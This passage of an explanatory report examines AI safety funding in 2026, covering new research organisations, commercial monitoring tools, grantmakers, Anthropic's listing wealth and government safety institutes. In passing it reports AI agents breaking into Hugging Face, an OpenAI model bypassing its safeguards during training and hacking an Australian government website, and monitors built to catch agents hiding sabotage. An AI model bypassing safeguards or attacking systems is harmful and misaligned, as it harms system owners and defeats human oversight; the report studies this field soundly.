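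Resolution admits that new organisations already struggle to find experienced founding researchers and that its own hiring may make this worse. It also doesn't plan to recruit people who still need much mentoring. So it could do excellent research and still leave the rest of the field with fewer potential founders and supervisors. It says it will work with other organisations that train people, and it has a small budget for grants to outsiders. It hopes to raise more later from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), written after that listing, discusses what a crash in AI companies' value would do to safety funding.

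Sampura Research, a smaller nonprofit, has raised $6.5 million and has pledges for another $4.2 million. Its founder, Rishub Jain, left Google DeepMind in May 2026, and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, plans to join him. They want to build a "judge" that combines human reviewers with AI to catch unsafe behaviour by AI agents, and to publish a ranking that compares it with human reviewers alone and AI reviewers alone.

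Jain had at first considered working as an independent researcher and asked Coefficient Giving for a small grant to cover his expenses. Jake Mendel, one of its programme officers, says the funder encouraged Jain to come back with a more ambitious proposal. It is now paying for 18 months of work. In 2023, by contrast, Apollo had an eight-person team and a research agenda, but its leaders had to spend much of their time looking for $1.4 million.

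Jain had already tested his idea at DeepMind, where he and his colleagues found in 2024 that people and AI together were only modestly better than AI alone at finding flaws. Some colleagues lost interest, and Jain left the team. An independent organisation lets him continue with a question that DeepMind's researchers had little enthusiasm for, which is an advantage if they gave up too soon. But their doubts may have been justified, and the advantage of human reviewers could shrink as AI improves. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, and eighteen months seems a reasonable time to find out.

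### Selling safety

A founder can also look for customers. AI developers pay for evaluations, training environments and research, and companies that let AI agents write code may pay for software that monitors them. Apollo sells such a tool, Watcher, and Luthien wants to enter the same market. Such a business could grow far beyond what donors would support, and its product would protect customers who have never heard of AI safety research.

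Investors put in money because they expect their shares to gain value. They may share the founders' concerns, as Apollo says its investors do, but the company will probably need more money later from people who care less. Investors and incubators can also influence a new organisation's legal form. Luthien changed from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation partly because Seldon Lab required a for-profit structure. Luthien also found grant decisions too slow for a market in which companies were adopting coding agents quickly.

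A company moves away from reducing risk when customers will pay for something easier. Suppose a company can design its monitoring tool either to stop agents from deleting files by mistake or to detect an agent that is hiding deliberate sabotage. Customers lose files every month and will notice if the tool prevents this. They may never see a case of sabotage, so they can't tell whether the tool would catch one, and they will complain if it interrupts their programmers with false alarms. The company can increase its sales by neglecting the harder problem, even though everyone there still cares about it.

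Another conflict arises when an organisation evaluates its own customers. Apollo plans to keep evaluating frontier developers' models while selling its product first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents. A developer could therefore be both the subject of a critical evaluation and a valuable customer. Apollo has set up a separate product team and expects donations to keep paying for some of its research, which should help. It also took money connected with the industry before it became a company. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists it among 11 recipients of more than $5 million from a fund that AI developers support.

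A new organisation's safeguards can depend heavily on its founders, as Luthien's do. Its charter allows for an independent mission director, but the company has put off appointing one and set no deadline. The founders' shares carry seven votes each. If other shares carry one, the founders keep a majority of votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. That protects the mission from investors for a long time, but not from the founders changing their minds.

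Kidd is fairly relaxed about such risks. He knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety field that sold training data or environments, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. His critic replied that this business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two. The low count is reassuring about the past, but the critic's point about profits is a good reason not to rely on it for the future. Coefficient Giving has taken a middle course. It will consider public benefit corporations that show a charitable purpose. It doesn't expect to fund other kinds of company, but offers to refer promising ones to investors who care about safety.

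### Failures and closures

Very little is known about how often new safety organisations fail. McAleese's list of technical organisations has only three closed groups and 67 active ones. If half of all the groups ever founded had failed, a rate Hobbhahn was willing to accept, there would be about 67 closed groups. Either far fewer than half have failed, or McAleese's web searches missed most of the failures.

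Even the cases on record are hard to classify. Apart Research had 21 days to raise $954,800 and warned that it might have to close or make drastic cuts. A funder who looked only at its finances that month might have counted it as a failure. But it survived, and in a later appeal it said that former participants had founded organisations including Geodesic Research and Asymmetric Security. The Meridian Institute, which first administered the developers' AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. But Meridian handled the fund's grants, so its closure is not evidence about research start-ups.

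Mergers and changes of legal form also make failures harder to count. Timaeus disappeared as a separate organisation because its staff joined a larger one, and Luthien's nonprofit was replaced by a company with the same founders. A count of the names that vanish from a directory would include both as failures. A group may also keep its website for years after its last employee has left.

Better figures would be easy to collect. Catalyze Impact has published the names of its eleven organisations, so anyone could check how many still have staff and what they have produced. Funders know far more, because they see who asks for a second grant and who gives up. Coefficient Giving could publish how much it gave each founder it supports through Tailwind and whether the organisation still exists two years later. The list should include founders who stopped early because their idea didn't work, since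 returning unspent money after six months is a much better result than continuing for three years without progress.

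## Who pays, and what limits the spending

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, is committing an average of nearly $3 million a day in 2026 and says it has too few staff to assess grants. Some organisations are still short of money, but there is now also a shortage of people to decide where it goes.

### Coefficient Giving's commitments

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mostly gives away the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion by the end of the year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

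Very large grants explain much of the increase. More than half of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks came in 2026. The largest for AI safety was $160 million to Resolution. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three.

If Coefficient Giving counts a grant in full in the year it approves it, actual spending will rise more slowly than these totals. The grants to Redwood and Epoch would add about $138 million to the 2026 total, but the two organisations would together receive only about $58 million a year.

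The press gives a different figure for Redwood, a grant of $36 million (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). This is most likely one year's share of the larger commitment, since two years at $36 million come to $72 million, which fits "more than $70 million", though it could be a separate grant. Epoch's figures follow the same pattern, since the $22.7 million grant on its donor list is a third of $68 million.

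### How the smaller funders decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. It recruits people who know the field, called recommenders, to spend a month or two assessing applications. Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollars and how quickly the value of further money would fall. Software combines the estimates, giving more weight to the recommenders a donor trusts most.

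If an organisation asks for $1 million, a recommender may think that the first $300,000 would save it from closing and that the last $300,000 would achieve very little, so the software can suggest granting part of the request. An applicant can get money if one recommender is very keen, even if the others are indifferent, which helps unusual projects. But the method is slow. Applications for 2026 closed between April and July, and the fund planned to announce its recommendations between September and November. A new fund, Lightcone Commons, uses the same method but aims for four rounds a year, with two months between the deadline and the decision.

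Manifund gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who choose projects on their own. A grant can take only a few days because no committee has to agree. One regrantor's bad judgement can waste money, but everything on the platform is public, so other people can at least see the mistake and object.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also tries to make grants quickly. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started it in 2023 to pool money from several donors and fill urgent gaps. BlueDot Impact began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to similar applicants, but it was reorganising in mid-2026 and warned of delays.

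| Funder | Approximate sums |
|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million in 2025, $20–40 million planned for 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30 million raised over three years |
| Manifund | $6 million in 2025, $3 million in the first half of 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact's fast grants | $4 million planned for 2026 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million a year |

Some of these sums are guesses from incomplete public information. The total is a little over $50 million a year, about 5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But the smaller funders can matter a great deal to someone who needs a first grant. Manifund's 234 grants in 2025 averaged about $26,000, compared with roughly $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving's published AI grants.

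Larger sums are beginning to come from other sources. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may direct around $350 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give $100 million.

### The shortage of grantmakers

In 2023 Open Philanthropy had only one person working mainly on technical safety grants, and she set a higher bar for new organisations partly because they bring complications. So staff time already limited spending then, and the money has since grown much faster than the number of people who can assess where it should go.

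A grantmaker finds projects, judges them and recommends how much to give. For a new proposal, the grantmaker may question the founders, ask experts about the plan and suggest changes. For a renewal, the grantmaker looks at what an organisation did with its last grant and whether it could use a larger one.

The slowest work is creating organisations that nobody has applied to start, such as one that would publish a credible scorecard of AI companies' safety practices. To free up staff for this, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals it would have liked to continue.

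In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It extended the application deadline for the role that month because too few people had applied. It often hires fewer people than it planned, and when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the money they would have directed usually goes unspent for another year.

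An occasional adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR, MATS and Apollo. If temporary advisers can find good uses for millions of dollars in a month or two, why does the largest funder need so many experienced staff?

The head of one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons:

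- It may want money from other donors, to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving.
- It could do something useful with more money, but less useful than the funder's other options.
- Its plans may have grown since its last grant, and staff can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal.

The last two reasons support the claim that staff are scarce, but the second doesn't. If Coefficient Giving decides a project isn't good enough, hiring another employee won't necessarily change that decision. Some of the difference between the two funders also comes from the kind of work they do, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly chooses among applicants.

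Coefficient Giving has hired generalist grantmakers straight from university who did well within 18 months but, like the organisations it funds, it can take only so many before it needs more experienced people to manage them. Many applicants for its senior posts would come from the same small group that could found or run safety organisations, so it competes with its own grantees for staff.

### Faster decisions and their risks

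In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and removed some steps, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who holds a Fields Medal, got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the funding 12 days after its first conversation with him.

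A quick decision also saves the applicant time. A founder who waits six months for an answer may lose the rest of the team to other jobs. Coefficient Giving also argues that money today is worth more to an organisation than money in two years, because hiring and planning take time that later funding cannot make up.

After a shorter investigation, a grantmaker may not know that a founder treated former colleagues badly, that another team is about to publish the same work, or that a research plan would mainly help developers. With only one other person approving the grant, enthusiasm that both share is also less likely to be challenged. At renewal, a funder that already likes an organisation may encourage it to grow faster than it can manage, as Redwood once did.

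How much this matters depends on the harm a bad grant can do. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate 10 proposals thoroughly or 20 quickly, and that 70% of proposals are good. A thorough investigation catches 80% of the bad ones and a quick one catches 50%. The grantmaker funds every proposal that seems good.

| | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| Ten thorough investigations | 7 | 0.6 |
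| Twenty quick investigations | 14 | 3 |

With these invented numbers, working quickly does more good overall unless a bad project does about three times as much harm as a good project does good. That seems unlikely for most research and training grants. It is more plausible for a group that handles dangerous information or plans to build powerful AI, so a funder should reserve its slower process for such groups. Grant size also matters, because a bad $300,000 grant wastes little money, while a bad $100 million grant can take dozens of scarce researchers away from better work.

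### What the extra money buys

Coefficient Giving's commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. McAleese estimates that technical staff grew by only about 21% a year up to 2025. If that rate continued, commitments and staff would compare as follows.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
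| Technical safety staff | about 500 | 604 | about 730 |
| Commitments per person | $340,000 | $580,000 | $1.4 million |

The last row doesn't show what anyone earns, because some of these people work for governments or AI developers, and some of the money pays for security and field-building or will last for several years. Staff numbers may also have grown faster in 2026. But money has clearly grown much faster than the number of researchers, so for now, at least, more of it must be going to things other than extra people.

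Extra funding could go towards higher pay. If salary budgets double while the number of staff rises by 21%, average pay rises by 65%. Higher pay adds research only if it attracts people from outside the field's nonprofits.

Epoch's grant is mildly encouraging on this point. The new funding is more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch over the previous four years, so the funder's annual support has risen at least 2.7-fold. If Epoch triples its capacity as planned, most of the money will have paid for more work. But Epoch needs economists and data specialists as well as AI researchers, so it can recruit from a larger pool than an alignment group can. Tsimerman's institute will also look for new people outside the field.

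Computing power is easier to buy than experience. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of model credits in a month. At that rate, a three-person team would spend $4.8 million a year, several times its salary bill. The spending can be worthwhile if AI agents do useful experiments or read records that nobody has time to read. It also returns some safety donations to the developers, who sell access to the models.

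A funder can ask grantees how much of a larger budget goes to new staff, raises and computing, but the answer wouldn't show whether the research was any good. An organisation can hire 20 people for work that nobody needs, and a researcher who already has good ideas may get more done with a larger computing budget than with another colleague.

### Wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI

Coefficient Giving is growing partly because it expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. Most of those donors would owe their wealth to AI companies.

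Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the public offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The total in that title is lower because it excludes extra shares that the banks bought afterwards.

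Almost all this money went to the company to spend on its business. The seven co-founders sold shares for about $2 billion before costs. The listing matters to charities mainly because founders and employees still own shares they will eventually be able to sell on a public market or give away.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity. In early 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. The Associated Press story *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, published by KSL, valued the same 80% at $112 billion at the listing price, roughly three times the earlier estimate.

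Employees have made pledges too, and Anthropic matches share donations three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. An early employee who donates $1 million of shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company could contribute about $53 billion.

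Much of this will first go into donor-advised funds. An employee gives shares to a charity that manages such a fund, gets a tax deduction straight away, and recommends later which organisations should receive the money. The employee can't take the gift back, but it can stay in the fund for years. Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027.

Anthropic has also announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion at the price UA.News uses. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions possible uses including donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers who lose out to AI. It says Anthropic's AI safety research will stay inside the company. The fund may still support outside safety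 organisations, but that doesn't seem to be its main purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that Anthropic has not yet explained how it will govern the fund.

Bradley Olson reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Axios, 2026) that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. That implies a value of $500 billion for the company, which looks low for late 2026. OpenAI doesn't plan to go public before 2027, but its foundation is already making grants. By summer 2026 the foundation had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes that year. A rough estimate is that $250 million of that will go to what it calls AI resilience, which includes the safety of models as well as cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people.

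### What has reached AI safety so far

Headlines about this wealth often add together things that are very different.

| Source | Amount | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Pledge, valued at the listing price |
| Anthropic's employees | about $23 billion | Estimated pledges; most shares not yet available |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | about $53 billion | Estimate that depends on employees' gifts and the share price |
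| Public Benefit Fund | about $80 billion | Shares set aside in a company-owned fund |
| AI wealth as a whole | about $40 billion a year | Projection for American philanthropy of every kind |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million | Grants announced by summer 2026 |

The projection of $40 billion a year comes from an interview with Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that Stan reports. The projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and so far only Anthropic has.

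Neither KSL nor UA.News reports a payment from Anthropic's new wealth to an AI safety organisation. The clearest completed gift they report is $50 million from the company to the city of San Francisco. Employees may have given to AI safety privately. Some could sell shares in February 2026, when Anthropic opened a sale of up to $6 billion. Donor-advised funds don't have to reveal whose recommendations they follow, so outsiders can't tell how much, if anything, employees gave.

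AI safety organisations will also have to compete for the money. Many Anthropic employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each donation. Its members give to global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety, and charities in those fields are preparing for Anthropic's wealth too.

If the founders gave away their $112 billion evenly over 20 years, with 5% going to AI safety, the field would receive $280 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If 20% went to AI safety, it would receive more than $1.1 billion a year, or about $560 million if the share price also fell by half. These estimates are too uncertain for a safety organisation to base long-term commitments on, such as a ten-year lease.

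### Depending on one funder

An organisation that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving can lose that money if the funder changes strategy or makes a mistake. Its leaders may also avoid work the funder dislikes without being asked to. If most organisations are in this position, the whole field may share one foundation's blind spots. Reporting on the subject can have the same problem. Transformer discloses, in an article that discusses Coefficient Giving's influence, that the foundation is its main funder.

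Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to support her group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation doesn't prove that motive, since a foundation can also reject a campaign it thinks won't work. But the two organisations have ties close enough to make people suspicious. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

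The field may be becoming less dependent on Coefficient Giving, even as the foundation grows. By rough public estimates, it provided about 70% of the money from the main AI safety funders in 2025 and will provide a little over half in 2026. These figures count some money twice, include uncertain estimates for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, and leave out governments and commercial customers.

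New donors don't necessarily bring new opinions about what to fund. Someone with $50 million to give away and a demanding job will probably ask an adviser, and Coefficient Giving and Longview are among the few with experience in AI safety. Coefficient Giving already advises dozens of other funders. If a hundred donors follow the same two advisers, an organisation those advisers dislike is hardly better off. Tallinn's money is therefore useful, since his priorities include legal limits on AI development that other donors may find too confrontational.

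Refusing Coefficient Giving's money would do more damage than accepting it, since nobody else could replace most of it soon. Organisations can make themselves less vulnerable by building reserves and looking for a second large donor before they need one. Coefficient Giving can help by funding other grantmakers without supervising their choices, and by giving several years' notice before it ends support. This notice will be especially important if the expected donors don't arrive, because many grantees will have grown to a size that only Coefficient Giving can sustain.

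### Scrutiny paid for with developers' shares

Stan is also concerned that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. If AI shares crashed, donors would have less to give, and evaluators might have to lay off staff just as developers were cutting their own safety teams.

Tying safety funding to AI companies' share prices has some merit, because the companies will probably be worth most when their systems are most powerful, which is also when society most needs people to examine them. But share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers, such as high interest rates. Researchers who lose their jobs when funding drops may not come back after prices recover.

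A crash in Anthropic's share price would probably hurt charities less than the collapse of FTX did. FTX's customers and creditors had claims on money that its founders had given away, so some charities had to return grants. Transformer cites Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, who points out that nobody would reclaim gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares if their price crashed. A charitable fund could also protect its grants from a later fall in the price by selling donated shares as soon as it received them and putting the money into a broad mix of investments.

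The donor still has an interest in the company after the shares are sold. Suppose an Anthropic employee has given an evaluator $5 million and still owns $50 million of shares. A report that lowers the share price by 10% would cost the employee another $5 million and embarrass their friends and colleagues. The evaluator may write the report anyway, but it will know that the employee might stop giving.

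Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends outside reviews by bodies with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best suited to do the reviews. An evaluator that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who own many.

Coefficient Giving isn't entirely separate from this money either, because the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and his wife moved into a nonprofit still gains value when Anthropic does well. Redwood, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. There is no sign that this connection affected the investigation, but a critic of an unfavourable report could use it to cast doubt on the findings.

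How much money from AI companies and their employees is acceptable depends on the recipient's work. A training programme or a research group that publishes methods anyone can test can take money from AI employees with little risk. An evaluator that judges Anthropic needs more distance from its donors. Employees could give to a pooled fund whose grantmakers own no AI shares and don't tell recipients who contributed, and the fund could pay evaluators several years in advance. Grants from the Public Benefit Fund would still be a problem, because Anthropic owns it. METR refuses money from AI companies, so it would have to decline these grants under its current rules.

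## What government institutes add

Tax revenue gives AI safety a source of money that doesn't depend on a few donors or on AI companies' share prices. Governments can use it to employ researchers or pay outside ones. They can also get their staff access to unreleased models, and they can create demand for experts through rules, as Illinois did when it made audits compulsory.

### The UK AI Security Institute

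Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in November 2023. UK AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, about twice the number McAleese estimated in 2025. It also has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion.

The government has kept adding to the institute's funding. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at its present budget. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, which would raise the annual budget by about 60% if spent over three years (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional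 Security's *Budget comments* (2026)). Very few people have the skills this unit will need, which are those of the people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

The institute's researchers test models before and after release. They measure how much a model helps with cyberattacks, how easily a user can get around its safeguards, and whether the model could evade human control. They also work on alignment and control methods. The institute publishes technical papers, a research agenda and a Frontier AI Trends Report. Its software for running evaluations, Inspect, is free, so small evaluators don't have to write their own.

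The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access voluntarily, probably in part because they get skilled testing in return. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities the institute found.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that this followed a controversy over signs that ministers were losing interest in AI safety. The minister responsible told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on. His account has held up fairly well, since the institute still studies alignment and launched a large fund for it five months after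 the name change.

### The American centre and the EU AI Office

The United States founded an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the same month that Britain founded its own. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan to CAISI from another federal fund, spread over two years.

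| | UK institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $88 million), before the new £120 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's total |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publications | Papers, trend reports, free software | Guidance and standards; model assessments halted in June 2026 |

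The centre has few staff, but many people consider them some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But at the end of September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, at least two of the centre's teams were not hiring, including the one that assesses frontier models and the one that manages agreements with developers (NIST, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that the centre doesn't have the resources for the tasks the government has given it.

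Unlike the other two, the EU AI Office is backed by law. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine companies that refuse. The right to examine a model is of little use without people who know what to look for, but the Commission normally hires only EU citizens, which rules out most British and American researchers. It can contract for their help instead, as the AI Office already has with METR, so European rules can provide work for independent organisations on other continents.

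Countries without a frontier developer also have reasons to join in. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. Australia's AI Safety Institute has little influence over how OpenAI trains its models, but it has joined a British-led fund for alignment research, which is probably a better use of a small budget than repeating British tests.

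### The Alignment Project

The UK institute launched that fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with just over £15 million (about $20 million) from several governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. This was a large sum for the subject. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined, and the total rose to £27 million. The later philanthropic grant to Resolution is by itself more than four times as large.

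The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries first sent in more than 800 short expressions of interest. Staff judged each on its relevance, feasibility, originality, likely usefulness and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Outside experts and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 won grants.

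About 7.5% of applicants therefore succeeded. An earlier institute programme, on making society more resilient to AI, was similarly selective and awarded 20 grants from over 300 applications. The timetable in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the shortlist, so the first cut must have been quick, but the rest of the process was slow. The institute announced the winners on 20 February 2026, more than five months after applications closed on 10 September 2025. By comparison, Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve Tsimerman's institute.

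Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, and average about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power and regular advice from one of the institute's alignment researchers, who may notice early if a mathematician new to the subject is working on the wrong problem.

The recipients work in eight countries (UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The institute describes three projects in detail:

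- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect more easily. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. They ask, for example, what a system should be made to forget.
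- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

If these examples are typical, the fund reaches people whom a safety nonprofit would struggle to hire. A Yale economics professor is unlikely to leave to join a five-person start-up, but may spend part of the week on alignment for a few hundred thousand pounds. The institute probably chose its most impressive examples, but it says the 60 projects also cover mathematics, learning theory and cognitive science. This part of the fund's work adds researchers to the field without needing a new organisation to employ them.

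OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports the company's statement that its money will only increase the number of projects the institute funds, not influence which ones it chooses. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI joined publicly on the day the institute announced the winners, and its money pays for about 12 extra projects at the average grant size. OpenAI could have more influence over a later round if the people running the fund hope for a second contribution and know which topics the company likes.

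A bigger worry is that the institute collects money from companies whose models it tests. The money goes to outside researchers and doesn't pay the testers' salaries, so the pressure on them is mild, but METR's rules would still forbid such payments. The British government seems unconcerned about such ties, since its planned AI Biosecurity Lab will use up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

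Public grants also have practical drawbacks for a new organisation. In February 2026 the institute promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer. It now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Its Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project, normally pays monthly in arrears, once the recipient has reported on agreed milestones (AI Security Institute's *Grants*). A university can easily wait for the money, but a nonprofit with two months' savings may be unable to pay its staff in the meantime, so its founder would need a philanthropic grant first.

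### New researchers or the same ones

Government institutes mostly hire their senior staff from the existing field. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. When a safety researcher leaves DeepMind for the institute, the field becomes somewhat more independent, but the number of researchers stays the same.

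The institute also hires people who would probably never apply to a safety nonprofit. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and some of its policy staff come from Downing Street and the national security services. Training programmes would struggle to produce such people, because their knowledge comes from years inside government.

A government institute's net effect on the field depends on who fills the jobs its staff left to join. To take invented numbers, suppose that 40 of an institute's 100 technical staff would otherwise have worked on safety elsewhere. The institute then adds 60 people to the field. If the employers who lost the other 40 replace them from the large surplus of junior applicants, the field grows by 100. But it has no more supervisors than before, and beginners may have replaced experienced researchers on 40 teams.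 This suggests that a public institute increases the number of researchers more reliably than it eases the shortage of senior ones.

People sometimes defend public bodies as training grounds for the rest of the field. The best example is Resolution, which Irving founded with several colleagues from the institute. He was an established research leader before he joined the government, so the institute didn't train him, though it may have trained some of his colleagues and it certainly brought them together. Staff also move to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, but she was already an experienced policy specialist when she became director. A few prominent departures are weak evidence of what happens to an ordinary research engineer after two years of testing models. The UK institute could provide better evidence by publishing where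 its former staff work and what they did before they joined.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, told Congress in July 2026 that he wants the American centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty". Staff would therefore be expected to leave after a time. Someone who had tested several companies' models for the government would be very useful to an audit firm when the Illinois law takes effect. Many would instead join the developers, which pay better, and this creates the same conflict of interest as at a nonprofit evaluator.

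### Pay, secrecy and voluntary access

Kratsios also told Congress that the experts the centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector. The Federation of American Scientists says in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* that federal hiring rules also make it hard to recruit technical staff quickly and to keep them. Britain tried to avoid this by designing its institute "like a startup in the government".

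A government job has other attractions. The UK institute's staff can study unreleased models from rival companies, and Leung also advises the prime minister. A researcher at Anthropic sees only Anthropic's models in such depth, and few nonprofits can get a minister's attention when they find something alarming. This access and influence may attract people for a few years, but probably won't keep many who have a family and a much better offer.

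Secrecy limits how much everyone else can learn from these people's work, because some results would help an attacker and others belong to the companies. Even officials may not get the full details. The Institute for Progress writes that American policymakers' briefings on AI are infrequent and tend to be high-level and sanitised. Free tools such as Inspect partly make up for this by letting outsiders repeat the method on other models. Developers' safety documents also include some of the UK institute's findings, but the developers decide what to include.

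Voluntary access has worked better in Britain than critics might have expected. Transformer reports that in the United States, neither the frontier developers nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. Voluntary agreements may be enough for everyday testing, but a government needs powers like the European Commission's, even if it rarely uses them, to deal with a developer that refuses.

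### Washington's changes of mandate and staff

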